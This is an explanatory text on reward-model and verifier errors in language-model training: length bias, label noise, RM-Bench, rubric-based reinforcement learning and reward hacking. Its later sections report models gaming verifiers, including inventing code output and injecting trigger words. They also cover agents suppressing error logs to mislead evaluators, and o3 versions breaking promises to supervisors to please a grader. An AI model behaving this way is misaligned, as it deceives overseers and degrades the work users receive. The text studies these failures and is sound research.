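Length is a much weaker clue in real data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research that found people preferred the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. Yet the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length. A perception error could help explain this. If a model perceives only length, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time, its best option is to score the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Its scores then depend entirely on length, even though length only weakly predicts the labels. A model that perceived what people cared about would gain less from using length.

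### When training gives no reason to use a feature

For one training pair, the push on the weight of feature $i$ is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)\,\Delta h_i,$$

where $m$ is the preferred answer's current lead and $\Delta h_i$ is the difference between the two answers on that feature. If the answers never differ on the feature, training doesn't adjust its weight. For example, if both answers in every pair give the right drug dose, nothing in the data teaches the model to penalize a wrong one.

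If the network doesn't yet compute whether a dose is right, training has to change the network itself. A feature that is easier to learn, such as length, can remove most of the gradient that would drive this change. Once length alone gives the preferred answer a lead of $m = 3$, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ that scales the gradient is about 0.05, a tenth of its value when the answers are tied.

Collecting more pairs with the same pattern doesn't solve either problem. In robotics experiments, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods gained little from more preferences, and attributed this to the methods' growing reliance on irrelevant features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve a language reward model, but adding curated pairs did.

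### What swapped labels do

Some labels are also wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller one, which was right about 67% of the time with the original labels:

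| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in points | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Swapping labels shrank the margin, the preferred answer's average lead, but barely changed accuracy. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Swapping 20% of labels lowers that chance to 73%, which corresponds to a lead of about 1. Accuracy doesn't change in this example because it counts only which answer wins, and the same answer still wins.

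The model's rankings changed as its margins shrank. Smaller margins aren't harmful in themselves, because halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged. With 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed 11% of its original verdicts, and with 30% swapped it reversed 20%. Many of these reversals must have canceled out in the accuracy figures, and some may be ordinary variation between training runs.

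Reliance on length seems to have grown as the labels got worse. Wu describes the correlation with length as rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The Pearson correlations in the table rise to 0.29 and then fall to 0.15. The correlation may rise because the model can learn to use length from noisy labels more easily than it can learn to recognize a factual error. With half the labels swapped, they contain no information about which answer is better, so any remaining preference for length must come from the original network, the training procedure or chance.

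Wu also swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This result is surprising because wrong labels on clear cases should contradict the signal most strongly. If the result holds up, it is worrying, because people are most likely to mislabel close cases.

Noise on this scale is plausible. When Wu asked 50 people to choose between replies from the same dataset, their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. In some trials, Wu then showed participants the reply they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of these trials. This suggests that many of their original choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't prove those choices were wrong.

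### How RM-Bench separates content from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) resembles the three rows of the length example. It has 1,327 pairs, each with a good answer and a bad one. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and programming, each pair has one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o. Other pairs test whether a reward model prefers responses that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

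They then produced every answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing each style of the good answer with each style of the bad one gives nine comparisons. The good answer has the richer style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the bad answer has the richer style in the three "Hard" ones.

One example shows both problems. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The error lowered the score by only 0.01 points, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. The tiny penalty could mean that the model failed to detect the error or that it gave the error almost no weight.

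The three accuracies allow a rough estimate of the two influences. Suppose the good answer's lead varies across pairs in a bell curve, and a style advantage shifts the curve without widening it. With $z$ as in signal detection theory,

$$\text{content} = z(\text{Normal}) \qquad\qquad \text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{Easy}) - z(\text{Hard})\right].$$

Both are in standard deviations of the lead. The scores in the first row come from the original RM-Bench paper, those for BR-RM from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), and the rest from *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

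| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.65 | 0.39 |
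| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The 2024 model did worse than guessing on Hard pairs because style affected its scores about as much as content did. About three quarters of the improvement in Hard accuracy from the first row to the last came from a stronger response to content, even though researchers often treat Hard accuracy as a measure of style bias.

The base model matters as well as the training data. The Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B versions of Skywork-V2 are similar in size and trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. Their style estimates are similar, but the Llama version responds much more strongly to content.

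The best average score on RM-Bench is 96.0%, which leaves little room for improvement. Newer systems don't necessarily do better. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. But RM-Bench may understate how often reward models miss errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble detecting factual errors that models made naturally than errors that researchers had told a model to insert. On that benchmark, the best Skywork-V2 model scored 87.9% on factuality and only 67.8% on following precise instructions.

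### Changing the weights without improving perception

If a reward model's main problem is too much weight on style, researchers should be able to reduce it without making the model better at detecting errors. Wang and colleagues did so by estimating how each training pair affected performance on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They gave more weight to pairs that should improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy, and retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

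| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The influence of style fell by about two thirds, while the response to content hardly changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because gains on Hard pairs offset losses on Easy ones.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changed only the reward head and left the rest of the network alone. They found the direction $C$ in the network's activations that varied with an attribute such as length, and removed some of the head's reliance on it:

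$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. Across five reward models, combining several such edits raised average Hard accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%. The edits left the network's activations unchanged, so the newly correct verdicts relied on information already in those activations. Part of the original error therefore came from bad weighting. The remaining errors could be failures of perception, or weighting errors that these edits didn't fix.

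### Testing for a loss of confidence

RM-Bench counts right and wrong choices, but a change in wording can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this. For each pair, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a confidence that the better answer is better. They then alter the prompt or the answers and calculate the confidence again. If $D_i$ is the drop in confidence for pair $i$, then

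$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean of } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}.$$

To check whether a drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the $D_i$ many times and count how often the resulting average is at least as extreme as the real one. If the alteration had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the real average should look like those from the random flips. They also correct for running many tests at once.

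The researchers tested 26 reward models with ten alterations. Five added noise to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, and five changed the answers' wording, length, format or language. On RM-Bench's general questions, the published table shows at least one statistically significant drop for 22 of the models (the figure in the text is 21). Translating the answers caused a significant drop in 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms caused one in 20.

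The Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-V2, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, was among them. Its effect size was 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. Its confidence rose when answers were longer or had more formatting. A model can therefore resist the style changes in RM-Bench and still be sensitive to changes in wording.

Some of these drops may be justified. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can blur the factual error that makes one answer worse, and the paper describes synonym replacement and translation as preserving the meaning but also as altering its core. The models also seemed more stable on mathematics and code, but many older reward models were close to guessing there, so their confidence could not fall much.

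### Process reward models that ignore style but miss broken logic

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, show a different pattern. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, edited mathematical solutions and recorded how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
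| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Extra words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| New numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither model gave much weight to style, but both responded unevenly to broken logic. Qwen's model gave the largest possible penalty to some solutions with a false assumption and almost none to others. The results for unrelated questions are unclear because the text describes Skywork's model as the one that reliably penalizes them, but the table shows a larger average drop for Qwen's.

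Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these models detect fluent reasoning but don't verify it. That seems too strong for Qwen's model, which usually detected when a solution's numbers didn't match the question. Differences in training may explain some of the other results. Qwen's model learned to find the first wrong step, while Skywork's learned to estimate whether a solution will succeed. In one example, the edit adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. If the rest of the solution never uses this assumption, the answer may still be right, so Skywork's model needn't lower its estimate much.

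Training on new kinds of errors can help with some and hurt with others. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that further training on data from planning problems raised the Qwen model's overall score on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step grading, from 65.5 to 67.5. But its score in one category fell from 99.7 to 49.9.

### Building pairs that separate the features

The length example suggests a remedy, which is to add pairs in which the features don't move together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

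1. A language model names the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. The language model rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse and tries to leave the rest alone. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
3. The researchers take pairs of original and rewritten answers, attach an unrelated question to each pair, and label the result a tie. Both answers are now useless, so differences in length or style shouldn't matter.
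4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them along with the original data.

For a tied pair with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. In the length example, a tied pair that differs by one unit of length has $\Delta = w_l$, so it pushes the weight on length toward zero. A pair that differs only in correctness has $\Delta = w_c$ and pushes the weight on correctness up. Together they determine both weights, which the original pairs could not do. Pairs of the second type also give the network a reason to compute correctness if it doesn't already.

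The method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance. But a network could learn to give equal scores only when both answers are off-topic and still favor length when the answers are relevant, so the tied pairs might not help. In the experiments, however, every version of Crome with tied pairs did better than the version without them.

The main baseline was RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving answers to other questions. On RewardBench, a Gemma 2 9B model that reads both answers together was 81.2% accurate with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. On safety questions, accuracy was 74.7% with RRM and 87.1% with Crome. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of changes that preserve meaning, such as rewording. But when the reward model scored answers one at a time, Crome was 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

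Crome depends on the language model that names the attributes and rewrites the answers. If that model doesn't recognize that a medical answer should mention a drug interaction, it won't create pairs that differ in whether they mention one, and the reward model gets no extra training in detecting the omission. The risk is greater in a variant of Crome that rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content and labels the two a tie. If the rewriting model overlooks a warning missing from the worse answer, the tie trains the reward model to give that warning no weight, so a perception error in the rewriting model becomes a weighting error in the reward model.

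For the main results, Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the attributes and rewrite the answers. When they used the open-weight Gemma 3 27B instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Gemma may have named less useful attributes, or named good ones but rewritten the answers less precisely.

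## What happens when a model is trained against a judge with each error?

A grader can do well on a test set and still be a bad target for training. The set is fixed, so overrating a kind of answer that makes up 1% of it lowers the grader's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more common, so a mistake that affected 1% of answers at the start of training can affect nearly all of them by the end.

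Pan and colleagues found that most of their faulty rewards were strongly correlated with the true reward, yet agents learned to exploit them. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents' networks grew, so the drop was hard to predict from results with smaller agents.

### Dividing effort between two qualities

Suppose a model has 10 units of effort to divide between completeness, $x_1$, and accuracy, $x_2$. The true value of its answer is $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, so each extra unit of either quality helps less than the one before. The table shows the split that maximizes each of four rewards:

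| Reward used in training | Completeness, accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ (correct) | 5, 5 | 3.22 |
| $2\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ | 6.67, 3.33 | 3.10 |
| $100\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ | 9.90, 0.10 | −0.02 |
| $\ln x_1$ | 10, 0 | Falls without limit |

Doubling the judge's weight on completeness lowers the true value by only 0.12. A judge that cannot detect accuracy does far more damage, because moving effort from accuracy to completeness always raises the reward. The true value is 2.20 when one unit of accuracy is left and −2.30 when 0.01 is left, and it keeps falling as accuracy approaches zero.

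*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy reward depends on only some of those attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute included in the proxy.

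The true value falls without limit only if, roughly, going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met.

The theorem covers anything the reward leaves out, whether the judge can't perceive it or gives it zero weight. Partial errors of either kind can be mild. If a judge detects accuracy only half the time, at random, accuracy gets half its usual weight on average, which leads to the same split between accuracy and completeness as doubling the weight on completeness. But a bad enough weighting error is nearly as harmful as not perceiving the feature at all, as the third row of the table shows.

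Without diminishing returns, even a moderate weighting error can push all the effort into one quality. Suppose each unit of correctness is always worth 3 and each unit of polish 1, as in the example of judges M and P. The best policy puts all 10 units into correctness, which gives a value of 30. Judge M gives polish more weight than correctness, so training puts everything into polish and the value falls to 10. Training against Judge P gives the same result, because only polish affects its scores.

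### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

It also matters whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as a keyword. With random errors, correct answers earn TPR − FPR more reward on average than incorrect ones. This gap is 0.21 for the agreeable judge from the programming example, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct answers.

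Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added errors to it, so they could track the models' true accuracy throughout.

Random errors slowed training but barely affected the final result. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo 3 learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

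Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right number, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the models could gain little by improving. Accuracy also leveled off too low when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models learned to write code and then make up its output.

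The difference came from what else the models did when they used each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained sound arithmetic, while those with Python code did not. In further tests with three-token phrases, training tended to collapse if a phrase was already common when training began and usually appeared in worse answers. Rare phrases that usually appeared in worse answers mostly disappeared on their own.

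The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of wrong numbers the verifier accepted to those on one side of the right answer. This meant strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, perhaps because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

Giving credit for an irrelevant word is a weighting error. Accepting a number close to the correct one is closer to a perception error, since the verifier treats a wrong number as right. Both errors did lasting damage because the models could trigger them reliably.

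### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Ghafouri's clinical judges couldn't detect a skipped laboratory check from the final answer alone. A model may also learn during training to control what the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for human evaluators.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

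Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −4 and skipping the installation 0, and suppressing error messages lowers the value of a success or failure by 1. Installing with errors visible is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0. When the installation succeeds, the evaluator can't detect the suppression, so it gives the full 6. When the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log is silent, just as it would be if the agent had skipped the installation. If the evaluator assigns only a 10% chance to a hidden failure, it scores a silent log at −0.5, which is 10% of −5. Suppressing errors then gets an average score of 2.75, compared with 1 for leaving them visible. Leaving errors visible scores higher only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

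An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Some programs log nothing when they succeed, and one who takes that silence as a sign of skipped work will reward an agent for producing a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call the agent's behavior "overjustification", and they use "deceptive inflation" for making results look better than they are.

They proved that if the policy that looks best to evaluators is not truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. This result holds if evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to how good they expect each outcome to be, and if what happened fully determines what the evaluators see.

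Developers can correct for this if they know what evaluators saw and what evaluators tend to assume about the rest. The correction led to the right policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary training chose the wrong one, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so developers couldn't learn from the feedback how much the evaluators would have minded the suppression.

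### A weak verifier and an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training against a rubric can go wrong. In verifier failure, the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric-design failure, the rubric leaves out something important, even if the verifier applies it correctly.

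Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a verifier marked as met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

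To measure verifier failure, they checked the model every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. A new credit counted as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it:

| Verifier | Incorrect new credits, medicine | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

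These percentages reflect the verifier's random mistakes as well as exploitation. The verifier will sometimes reject a criterion at one check and accept it at the next by mistake, and such mistakes will make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements become rarer. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the weak verifier's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. The medical results were similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

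The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe 53,447 incorrect credits and grouped the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%):** the criterion requires several things, and the verifier accepts an answer with only some of them.
- **Implicit content (34.6%):** the verifier gives credit for something the answer never states.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%):** the verifier accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

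Most of these look like perception errors, because the verifier registers something that isn't there. Partial satisfaction could also come from leniency, if the verifier detects the missing part but counts the rest as enough. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Using a strong verifier didn't solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared medical answers from before and after training with this verifier, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

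The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on what an answer should contain and only 8.6% on whether it was correct or avoided unwanted content. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the two-quality example, with the model's effort moving to what the rubrics reward, though Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational.

The preference for the original model also comes from LLM judges. Judges often overlook missing facts, so without a rubric the panel may have given the trained model too little credit for completeness. But that wouldn't explain the loss of factual correctness.

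A rubric can reward a false claim directly. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. The rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as if it showed the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

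Such answers succeeded against 8–26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 especially hard questions, the lowest rate was 36%, but no such answers succeeded against reference rubrics based on what the evidence supported. The rates are uncertain because changing only the setup that checked for dishonest answers raised one result from 33% to 76%. Qin and colleagues didn't train a model on these rubrics, but training would favor the same answers if a model produced them.

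### Why a constant bias is harmless

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while real quality stagnates or falls. Both of the errors can contribute to $B$. A judge that rewards self-praise adds undeserved credit, and a judge that misses a false claim fails to subtract a deserved penalty.

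If $B$ is the same for every answer, it can't cause hacking, because equal shifts in scores don't affect training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a related argument to detect hacking. If the training judge scores every answer 10 points too high, its score will stay 10 points above an accurate reference score. If the two scores diverge, the bias must have changed along with the answers.

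The two scores diverged when Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the reference score on a separate benchmark. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same benchmark answers climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini was increasingly crediting repetitive, template-like answers, though the reference judge's bias could also have changed.

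A bonus for one feature differs from a constant bias because the model can raise its score by adding the feature. Wang and colleagues showed this by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight tests. This kind of weighting error alone can leave a model worse than before training. Training on health questions without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

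Once every answer in a group contains self-praise, the bonus cancels out, and training can again favor the better answers. But an answer without self-praise still misses the 0.5 bonus, so training won't remove the habit unless leaving it out raises the rest of the score by more than 0.5.

The model began exploiting some bonuses much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it started around step 116 for particular words, 301 for a special format and 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature accompanied successful answers early in training. A feature that good answers tend to share becomes more common even before the model learns to exploit the bonus.

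### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a better verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier, compared with 2.26 with the weaker one. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier every tenth step also helped, largely restoring training that had leveled off too early, but training that had collapsed needed one every second step. The models often kept the behavior that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct work.

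Developers can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model's answers were when it could see the rubric and when it couldn't. The gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's own scores kept rising, so developers couldn't use them to decide when to stop.

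Rubric dropout randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. Suppose each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\delta_k$ is how far an answer is above or below the group's average on it. Dropout multiplies the answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

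Compare an answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion with an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four. At $f = 0.5$, both have an average advantage of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal from an answer that depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, which are averages over steps 400–600 for the 8-billion-parameter model:

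| Training | Reference score, medicine | Reference score, science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria left out | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria left out | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight.

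Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a reference score of 27.0% in medicine. The model may have been learning to exploit those criteria. Neither method adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training, and developers could combine this approach with dropout.

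Two other approaches come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An agent could leave every attribute the proxy omits as it was. In the two-quality example, if both qualities start at 2 and accuracy stays there, raising completeness to 8 increases the true value from 1.39 to 2.77. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. People could also keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Under the model's assumptions, combining the two approaches leads to the best possible outcome, but people must be able to notice what has changed and still be free to change the reward.

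### Models that learn to follow their grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they want.

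The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained models to believe that the grader and OpenAI's leadership have different preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

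They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

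The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to follow the grader's preference also grew during training, by varying amounts, across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. In gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

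The invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The results also apply mainly to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training.

If reward-seeking is common, correcting a judge's errors will improve a model's behavior but may not change the model's goal. A model that exploited the old judge's failure to penalize false claims would become more accurate when trained against a judge that penalizes them. It could still make false claims wherever it expected the new judge to miss them.
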